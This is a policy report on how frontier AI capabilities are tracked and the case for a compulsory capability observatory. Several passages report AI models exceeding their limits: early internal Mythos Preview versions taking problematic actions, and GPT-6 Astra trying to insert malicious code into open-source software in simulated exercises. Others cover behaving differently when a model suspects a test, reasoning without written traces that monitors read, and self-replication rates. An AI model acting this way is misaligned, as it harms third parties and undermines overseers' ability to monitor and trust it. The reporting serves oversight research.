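# Tracking what frontier AI can do: today's voluntary efforts and the case for a central, compulsory observatory

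## What is capability tracking, and what would an observatory be?

Capability tracking is the repeated measurement of what the most advanced artificial intelligence systems can do, so that they can be compared with each other and over time. The companies that build these systems do some of this work, and non-profit testing groups and government institutes do the rest, mostly with the companies' consent. Since 2021, researchers, advocacy groups and legislators have proposed giving the work, or much of it, to a public body, sometimes called a "capability observatory" in this report. Several of the later proposals would require companies to take part. There is no standard plan for an observatory, and the proposals differ, sometimes a lot, in what it would examine and how it could act on its findings.

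### The basic terms

The systems being tracked are general-purpose AI models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text, images and other data. They can write software, answer questions in biology or plan a journey without having been built for any one of those tasks. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples from March 2025. Any such list goes out of date quickly, and a law needs a more stable definition. California's SB 53 (2025), a transparency law for the companies that train these models, counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later rounds of training.

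A *capability* is something a model can do when a competent person prompts it well and gives it suitable tools. It is distinct from what the model usually does and from the harm that may follow. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes one model that the company released in two forms in September 2026. Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Someone who tested only Fable 5.1 would learn how it behaves in those fields, but could easily underrate what the underlying model can do.

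An *evaluation* is a structured test of a model, including the tasks, tools, grading and reporting. A *benchmark* is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks, so that different people can compare scores. SWE-bench, for example, consists of real software problems from the code-hosting site GitHub, and the score is the share that a model resolves. Other evaluations take far more labour. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of practice among the large developers, includes a test for biological weapons risk in which novices attempt a simulated version of the core steps, with and without access to a model. The testers then measure how much the model raises the novices' success rate.

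Any such result depends on *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, describes the usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers can write prompts that break a problem into parts, give the model a command line or internet access, generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise each other's answers. According to research that UK AISI cites, these techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. A low score may therefore reflect either a weak model or careless testing.

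Developers attach consequences to some results. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer or a government has said that it will act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two of them. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release. (A coverage threshold, such as California's 10^26 operations, does another job: it decides which models or companies a rule applies to.)

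*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines *internal deployment* as making a system available only within the organisation that built it. The paper distinguishes this from development because the system is already in use. A typical case is a coding agent that reads the company's private code and launches training runs. In ordinary technical usage, "deployment" includes internal use, but SB 53 uses the verb "deploy" only for making a model available to a third party and covers internal use in separate provisions.

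A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long and covers weapons-related tests, cybersecurity, the model's behavior and its benchmark scores.

Tracking a capability requires measuring it repeatedly, however good any single measurement is. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), an early proposal for a government role, distinguishes measurement, which reduces uncertainty about some question, from monitoring, which continues the measurement over time. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, models completed fewer than 5% of a set of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and more than 40% by the time of the report. The later figure alone would show that models still failed more often than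 they succeeded, but not how quickly they were improving.

### One model from training to release

Suppose a company starts training a model called Alder in January and releases it to the public in September. This sequence is common, and Anthropic has published enough about Claude Mythos Preview to provide a real parallel for much of it.

The first information about Alder's abilities appears during training. The longest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Engineers can follow its progress through perplexity, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the next piece of a text. If perplexity on scientific papers keeps falling, the model is probably getting better at science, and the engineers can see this before ordinary benchmarks are much use. They also save snapshots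 of the model and can try small parts of a benchmark on them. Anthropic saw early signs of very strong general capabilities in Mythos Preview at this stage. In Alder's case, a few teams inside the company hold all this information. If the company rents its chips, the data centre's owner may know roughly how large the training run is, but not what the model can do.

In April the company turns to internal testing. Its staff alternate between further training and evaluations, and they test several versions of Alder, including a "helpful-only" one without safeguards, which comes closer to showing the full capability. The tests produce scores, complete records of the model's attempts, notes on which prompts and tools made a difference, and many failed experiments. The developer holds nearly all of this material, though outside testers may see part of it. For example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview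 to external groups, including government organisations, to examine risks in areas such as cybersecurity and loss of control. Those groups know what they found in those areas, but the rest of the test record stays with the developer, and the public eventually reads a selection from it.

In May the staff start to use Alder for their own work, so the evidence now comes from real tasks with real consequences rather than test questions. It shows how much of the company's code Alder writes, how long it can work without help, what it gets wrong, and whether it does things that nobody asked for. Anthropic was worried enough about this stage to hold its first 24-hour review of a model's conduct before widespread internal use, to gain some assurance that Mythos Preview would not damage internal systems. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic later reported that early internal versions had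 taken a few problematic actions, and that using the model had exposed problems in its safety processes. Readers outside the company could learn this from the system card of 7 April, six weeks after internal use began.

Nothing forces such evidence to become public at the time. Kwon and Casper point out that when a product is on the market, users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. Internal use generates none of these signals. An internal system also lacks the version numbers and release dates that customers expect, so the company can retrain Alder or connect it to other systems whenever it likes. By June, Alder may be noticeably more capable than it was when the testers examined it in April. Even a developer's formal risk process may cover only some internal systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to covered models that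 OpenAI has deployed externally, but to internal ones only "in some cases", in connection with the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

Limited access follows in July, when a few dozen organisations receive Alder under contract. They learn how it performs on their own problems and share some of this with the developer. Anthropic stopped at this stage with Mythos Preview. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so the company offered it only to partners for defensive security work. Anthropic said that its policy on severe risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had not required the restriction. It still published a system card, its first for a model that it did not put on general sale. If Alder's developer falls under SB 53, it too must publish a report by July, since the Act counts access for partners as deployment unless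 the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A system card meets this requirement.

Everyone else can test Alder only from September. Independent evaluators run their benchmarks, and users discover abilities and failures that the developer missed. The public record is fairly rich from this point, but it covers the version on sale, with its safeguards. The company's engineers may well be working with Alder's successor by now.

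### Incident reports, audits and licences

Capability tracking is easy to confuse with three other kinds of oversight that deal with the same companies and often appear in the same bills.

Incident reporting starts from an event. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", such as a death or injury after the developer loses control of a model. Another example is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a model's skill at breaking into computers doubled between May and July, that alone would not be an incident. An incident can also happen without a new capability, for example when someone uses an old model carelessly. Lawmakers sometimes conflate incidents with capabilities. The California legislature justified incident reports partly as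 a way for government to respond when advanced capabilities emerge. A House bill of June 2026 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, but PYMNTS headlined its account *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). A body that receives reports only of activity will learn about a dangerous capability after someone, or some model, has used it.

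A safety audit compares conduct with a standard. The auditor of Alder's developer would ask whether the company ran the tests that its published safety framework promised, whether the right people reviewed the results, and whether the safeguards were in place. The company could pass even if Alder's abilities grew faster than anyone expected, because it had run the tests it promised. Audits are nevertheless quickly becoming a priority in American AI policy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, a task force on AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

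Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission to release a model. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff has introduced, would require this for advanced models. Hashim and colleagues consider this requirement in effect a formal version of what the Trump administration already does, and ARI (2026), an advocacy group with its own blueprint for federal rules, wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Without capability information, a licensing authority would have little to base its decisions on. But a body could measure capability without any power to block a model, just as a national statistics office measures inflation without setting interest rates. It could also track a model that its developer never means to release and so would never submit for a release licence.

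### What makes a body an observatory

*Information Markets and AI Development* (Clark, 2023) used the heading "Technical Observatories for Better AI Governance", so the word has some history in this field. It needs a firmer definition as a label for the wider family of proposals, and here it means a body with three properties. It is central, meaning that it alone collects capability data on all frontier developers and makes the data comparable. Participation is compulsory for those developers. Observation is continuous, though not necessarily daily, and goes on through training and internal use whether or not a release is near.

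Governments can have any of these without the others, and most existing or proposed schemes lack at least one. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a central but voluntary scheme in which developers could send one government office their capability evaluations and computing requirements for a limited set of new models, before and during deployment. The White House's testing framework, which officials finalised in August 2026, is also voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* (2026) reported in September that the public could not read it. Under either scheme, Alder's developer could choose whether to tell a central office about the model.

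A compulsory scheme can also be limited to releases. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, in The Next Web, reports that OpenAI's request includes common testing for itself and its competitors, with evaluations that models must pass before deployment. An authority with those powers could insist on seeing Alder's results. But if it could do so only when a model was about to be deployed, it might not see them until early summer, when staff had been using the model for weeks and the first signs of its strength were months old. SB 53 requires public reports at a similar point, and these aren't collected centrally, since each developer posts them on its own website.

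Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021 that governments lead the tracking and collect data continuously, without compulsion. They expected officials to analyse commercially available products and said they were not seeking privileged access to company information. That was a reasonable way to track facial recognition products, one of their main examples, but officials using it would learn very little about Alder before September.

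One small part of SB 53 has all three properties, at least on paper and for one state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The duty is compulsory, the summaries go to one office, and the duty applies even when the developer isn't planning a release. But the Act doesn't require the developer to send the scores, the test conditions or the records of the model's attempts. An official would need these to compare Alder with a rival's model, or with Alder itself three months earlier.

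## Who tracks frontier AI capabilities today?

An official who wanted to compare Alder with its rivals today would have to combine information from system cards, outside tests, British government findings and two large annual reports. Nobody coordinates the trackers. Some need more help from developers than others, and this largely determines what they can find out.

### Developers

The most detailed results come from the developers themselves. A system card usually appears on the day of a release, and Anthropic published cards for three models between 1 September and 9 November 2026. The developer pays for the tests, chooses most of them and decides which results to print. Outsiders can criticise the selection, and they do so quickly. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reported that in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this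 shape a substantive choice. Three days after the card came out, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic had given little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result, so readers couldn't tell how far to discount the other findings about its conduct.

Safety frameworks set out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research charity in Berkeley, California, introduced the idea in 2023 and later compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve included safeguards for deployment, but only nine had capability thresholds, and only seven addressed elicitation. The most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Other concerns varied. Google DeepMind's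 framework covered harmful manipulation, Meta's was limited to cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and Cohere's covered risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs. Two developers could therefore keep every promise they had made and still publish results with few tests in common. METR also counted twenty companies that had promised a framework at or after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, but only twelve had published one, and the promise carried no penalty for those that had not.

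Developers exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. One of its three tasks is to help companies, governments and researchers share what they know. The Forum publishes accounts of how companies test their models, but it doesn't publish a running comparison of the results.

### Independent testers

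METR mainly tests whether models can carry out long pieces of work on their own, especially in AI research. It can examine a public model at any time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports one such examination, done for METR in November, and concludes that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure. The charity also studies the people who use the models. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight.

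METR can test an unreleased model only if the developer invites it. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave it ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 with the model's reasoning visible, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR took no payment. It drafted a summary for the system card, which Anthropic could review and edit, and then approved the final text. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*.

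Outside testing doesn't always give a firm answer, even when the developer cooperates. In June 2026 METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly because of a little extra evidence from Anthropic. In September METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 and stressed that it had not tried to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Readers can easily miss that caveat when a company cites METR's findings as consistent with its own risk assessment, as Anthropic did in the Mythos 5.1 card.

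Publication can also lag. METR made its observations about Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, but the public could not read them until the launch on 9 November. Four days before the launch, METR had published a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which used much more internal information and called the Mythos snapshot "Model 3 Early".

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, combines many benchmark scores into a single index and collects data on chips and data centres. Its staff sometimes check the index against more practical tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

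Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, runs models through a common set of tests and records their speed and cost. Claude Fable 5.2 leads its Intelligence Index with a score of 65. O'Shei (2026) pointed out in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that the model took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to reach that score. A buyer may care more about speed and cost than about a few points on the index.

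Groups that test the public version of a model need little from its developer, but the model's safeguards can affect their scores. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis evaluated the model shortly before its launch, Fable 5 passed roughly 8% of the tasks in the company's index, mostly science questions, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis counted those answers, so its published score reflected both models. Vals AI, another testing company, published two scores, one counting the older model's answers and one treating every refusal as a failure. Neither company could test Mythos 5, the less restricted version, but METR could because Anthropic had given it access.

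Concordia AI, based in Beijing, focuses on dangerous capabilities in its *Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports. It tests Chinese, American and European models on benchmarks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and loss of control. The reports began in 2025 with the aim of quarterly publication. The series comes closer than most to regular, comparable tracking across countries, although standard benchmarks are a weaker measure of a model's limits than METR's longer tasks.

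### The British government's tester

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, has its own agreements with developers. UK AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023, using methods that range from automatically graded questions to trials with human participants. It has published trends from its tests, and its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025.

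AISI found that models' average success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks had risen from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. In 2025 it tested the first model that could complete tasks usually requiring more than ten years of experience. AISI also measured the length of cyber tasks by how long an expert would need to do them. The length that models could complete half the time was doubling at least every eight months or so. On open-ended science questions, experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and the best models beat those scores by up to 60%.

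AISI also tested whether such knowledge is useful to people without scientific training. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. In simplified tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though AISI had no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously. Safeguards also improved, with one model taking 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier, but AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

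These figures are a good guide to how fast the frontier is moving. AISI usually ran each task ten times per model and tracked the best result so far. But it chose not to compare named models or developers, and it withheld details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. An official could use the trends to judge whether Alder was likely to be dangerous, but not whether it was ahead of a particular rival.

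### The annual syntheses

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026 compile much of this evidence. The safety report reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to it, and about 30 countries back it. The *AI Index* also covers investment, employment and public policy. Both depend mainly on other people's measurements, so they are unlikely to include results that companies have not published.

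| Tracker | What it measures, and on which models | How often | Who pays | Terms of access | What it may publish | If a developer declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Abilities, risks and safeguards of their own models | At most major releases | The developer | Full internal access | What the developer chooses, subject to law | No card, unless a law requires one |
| Frontier Model Forum | Testing practices at frontier companies | Irregularly | The industry | Membership | Accounts of practice | The company stays outside the exchange |
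| METR | Long tasks and AI research, on public and some unreleased models | Around launches, with periodic updates | Donors; Anthropic pays nothing for tests | Public access, or an agreement with the developer | Its own results; developers may review text about unreleased models | METR waits for the release |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks, a combined index and practical tasks, mostly on public models | Continuously | Mainly grants | Mostly public access | Its own results | Epoch tests the public version |
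| Artificial Analysis | Benchmark scores, speed and cost of major models | At or soon after launch | Business customers | Public access, sometimes early access | Its own results | The company tests after launch |
| Concordia AI | Dangerous-capability benchmarks on Chinese, American and European models | Quarterly, by design | Concordia AI | Mostly public access | Its own results | It tests the public version |
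| UK AISI | Security-related abilities and safeguards of frontier models | Continuously; first trends report in December 2025 | British taxpayers | Voluntary cooperation, or public access | Trends, and findings on single models, often in the developer's card | It cannot compel access before release |
| *AI Index* | Published evidence on AI and its effects | Yearly | Stanford and its supporters | Public and partners' data | Its full synthesis | Stanford uses what is public |
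| *International AI Safety Report* | Published research on general-purpose AI | Yearly, with shorter updates | Mainly the British government | Mostly public research | Its full synthesis | The experts use what is public |

### GPT-6 Astra through several trackers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from several outside groups that tested the model before its release on 3 September 2026. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, but the groups' separate results are more complicated than that single rating.

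Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest and never broke a fully hardened target. In tests by OpenAI's own experts, however, Astra broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. It also developed a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

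The test conditions may explain much of the difference. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 assisting agents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. The targets may have differed too, but OpenAI withheld the product names because the flaws might still be unpatched. Someone who saw only Irregular's results might conclude that well-protected systems were still safe from Astra, while someone who saw only OpenAI's might underestimate how often it fails. Together, the results suggest that Astra can defeat some hardened systems when it has enough time and help, though not reliably.

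In biology, OpenAI and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, gave Astra similar virology tests but treated its refusals differently. OpenAI reported a score of 55.8% on a set of SecureBio's questions, or 63.1% when it counted refusals as correct answers. SecureBio excluded refused questions and reported 57.8% on its virology test. All three figures are well above the 31% that OpenAI uses to represent a strong human expert, so the treatment of refusals doesn't matter much here, though it would for a model close to a threshold. SecureBio also found that Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on a test about human pathogens, which suggests that its biological abilities had not improved in every area.

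UK AISI measured how well Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers rely on written reasoning to notice when a model is planning something it shouldn't, so a model that can work without it is harder to supervise. AISI estimated that Astra could solve, half the time, problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, outside researchers then tested a broader set of tasks and estimated that the figure was probably 15 to 40 minutes. Their estimate is rough because Astra could do nearly everything in the set, but the agreement between two different sets of tasks makes a large jump much more believable. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028.

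The test results differ most on Astra's conduct. OpenAI planted an unauthorised shortcut in some extremely difficult hacking exercises, and Astra never attacked it. UK AISI built simulated exercises in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into open-source software. With more explicit instructions, this fell to 2 in 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so AISI was unsure whether it would do the same in reality. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had only three days with Astra and was similarly cautious about the low rates of misbehaviour it found. Still, OpenAI's exercise alone would have given readers too much confidence in Astra's conduct.

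ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that a model's score can depend heavily on the setup used to test it. ARC Prize tests models on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and its standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 62.7% with this setup and 99.9%, at a lower cost, with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. AISI found a related effect on SWE-bench in late 2024, when better supporting software raised the average success rate by almost 40%.

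There was little evidence to combine on AI self-improvement, a subject that matters a great deal for an observatory. OpenAI placed Astra below its "High" threshold for self-improvement, and the card supports this with five of OpenAI's own evaluations and no outside ones. METR examined the subject for Anthropic's models that autumn. A reader comparing the two companies would have had an outside view of Anthropic's models and, at launch, mainly OpenAI's own account of Astra.

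### What the voluntary system does well

Much of the evidence about Astra was available on the day of its release, and the testers had kept their tests up to date. UK AISI designed its simulated exercises after models had attacked real open-source projects. OpenAI dropped cybersecurity tests that had become too easy and added new ones, including a set of flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. An agency that had to consult on every change to its test list would probably have found it difficult to keep up.

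The system also lets specialists disagree. A single agency might have chosen only one of ARC Prize's two setups, or relied on a capability index without testing the leading models on a day's office work. It would struggle to employ all the virologists, security researchers and software engineers who now test models for different organisations. Their independence from each other is useful, since the estimates of Astra's unwritten reasoning would be less convincing if they had all come from one team.

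Governments already build on this work. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the kind of framework that companies first adopted voluntarily, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities. UK AISI used outside data to estimate that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. It used its own tests and METR's method to estimate how quickly cyber abilities are growing.

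## How is capability measured over time, and how far can the measures be trusted?

Producing a single test score is fairly easy, but comparing it with a score from two years earlier is much harder, because newer models usually score near the maximum on the old test and nobody ran the new test on the old models. Most long-run comparisons now rely on METR's time horizon, which measures ability in hours of human work, and Epoch AI's index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed another measure, based on how well a model predicts text, and the debate over it continues.

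### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

The method starts with a set of computer-graded tasks, originally 170, in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. One of the longest, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. The more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow person distorts less than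 an ordinary average. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

The model then attempts the same tasks, about eight times each, inside a program that lets it run commands and see the results. Its success rate generally falls as tasks get longer, and the researchers fit a logistic curve to this decline:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and β is the slope, or how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length. Fitting finds the h and β that best match the model's record. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

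Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alder has a 50% horizon of eight hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A two-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −1.2 and Alder's chance of success is about 77%. A 32-hour task is two doublings longer, and the chance is about 23%. The same curve also gives a stricter measure, the 80% horizon, which is the task length at which Alder succeeds 80% of the time. It is about 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, or roughly 1.6 hours. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

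GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes in April 2025. Over those six years, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes later in 2025, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, added in February 2026, was about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

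METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against taking an eight-hour horizon to mean that a model can work alone for eight hours or do any job that fills a working day. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and their success varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons in other fields can be much longer or shorter than in software.

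The people whose times METR uses are also slowed by being new to each task. On a small set of problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it, and the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio held generally, an eight-hour horizon would correspond to roughly 30 to 90 minutes of work by someone who knows the project. Models also do worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, though Kwa and colleagues found that they were improving at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks.

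Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth rate than in any one model's horizon, because if a set of tasks happens to be easy for AI systems, every model's horizon comes out too long but the growth rate may hardly change. However, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly became harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR's model assumes. A model can therefore get from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling on METR's chart need not reflect steady progress in anything else.

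The estimates become very uncertain at the top of the scale. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 tasks in the set would take a person more than eight hours, and some of those had estimated rather than measured times. Choices about the analysis matter more when the data are this limited, and two revisions in 2026 changed the results for the same models. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, which cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

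The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but this is expensive. Timing several people on a 32-hour task means paying each of them for most of a working week, and some will fail the task. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on predicting human times from models' results, points out that METR's approach requires a separate human study for each benchmark. When the available tasks are no longer hard enough, testers have to rely on other evidence, as METR did in June 2026 after Claude Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no previously tested public model had solved. By September, METR was basing its assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on information from Anthropic and on past trends, supplemented by a few tests of its own. This is a reasonable way to use limited time, but it makes the outside measurement less independent of the developer.

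In November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. One of the new tasks was to design an AI evaluation, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. The original time horizon would have missed this weakness because it includes only tasks that a computer can grade.

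### Many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does not require anyone to time people. Epoch AI calculates it from scores on 41 benchmarks, using a method that educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model has an ability and each benchmark has a difficulty, and the expected score depends on the difference between them:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

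The slope describes how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates abilities and difficulties together from the whole table of results, and also estimates how uncertain those values are. Models rank higher if they do well on hard benchmarks, and benchmarks count as hard if capable models do badly on them.

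This works only if the tests overlap. Suppose an old model has taken tests A and B, and Alder has taken only tests C and D. The formula depends on the difference between ability and difficulty, so an analyst could add 20 points to Alder's ability and to the difficulties of C and D without changing any predicted score. The results would fit equally well whether Alder was far ahead of the old model or far behind it. Suppose another model has taken both B and C. Its single ability has to explain both scores, which fixes the difficulty of C relative to B and so places Alder and the old model on the same scale. A chain of such links allows Epoch AI to compare models that never took the same test, but a few bad results on a linking test could distort the comparison.

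The ECI is useful for detecting changes in the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score began to grow almost twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards models for successful answers. METR's time horizon showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October that year. Because both measures accelerated, it is more likely that progress really did speed up, but when and by how much remain uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, suggests that the method could also detect a sudden acceleration caused by AI systems automating AI research.

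Small differences in score may not reflect real differences in capability. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so a model that scored 152 might be more capable. The points also have no natural unit. As with IQ, we can treat a gain from 130 to 140 as equal to a gain from 140 to 150 only if we accept the assumptions of the statistical model behind the scores.

A single number also hides uneven abilities. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the reverse pattern. No single scale can reproduce both patterns, and researchers have since tried a version that measures four skills separately. A government concerned about cyberattacks would want at least a separate scale for cyber skills. A high general score also isn't a good guide to performance in every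 practical job, as Hong found with Epoch's own work.

### How tests wear out

A benchmark distinguishes between models only within a limited range of ability, because they all score near zero if it is too hard and near the maximum if it is too easy. The newsletter Understanding AI illustrates this with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on which random guessing would score 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, but GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2% in 2025, even though models had improved greatly since GPT-4. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score much above 93% without cheating. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

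In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the software problems in SWE-bench, had lost its value (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores, and many of the automatic tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which would lower them. Readers couldn't tell from the published scores alone which effect was larger, or whether the balance had shifted from one model to the next.

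Even a demanding test of practical work may not stay difficult for long. The *Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

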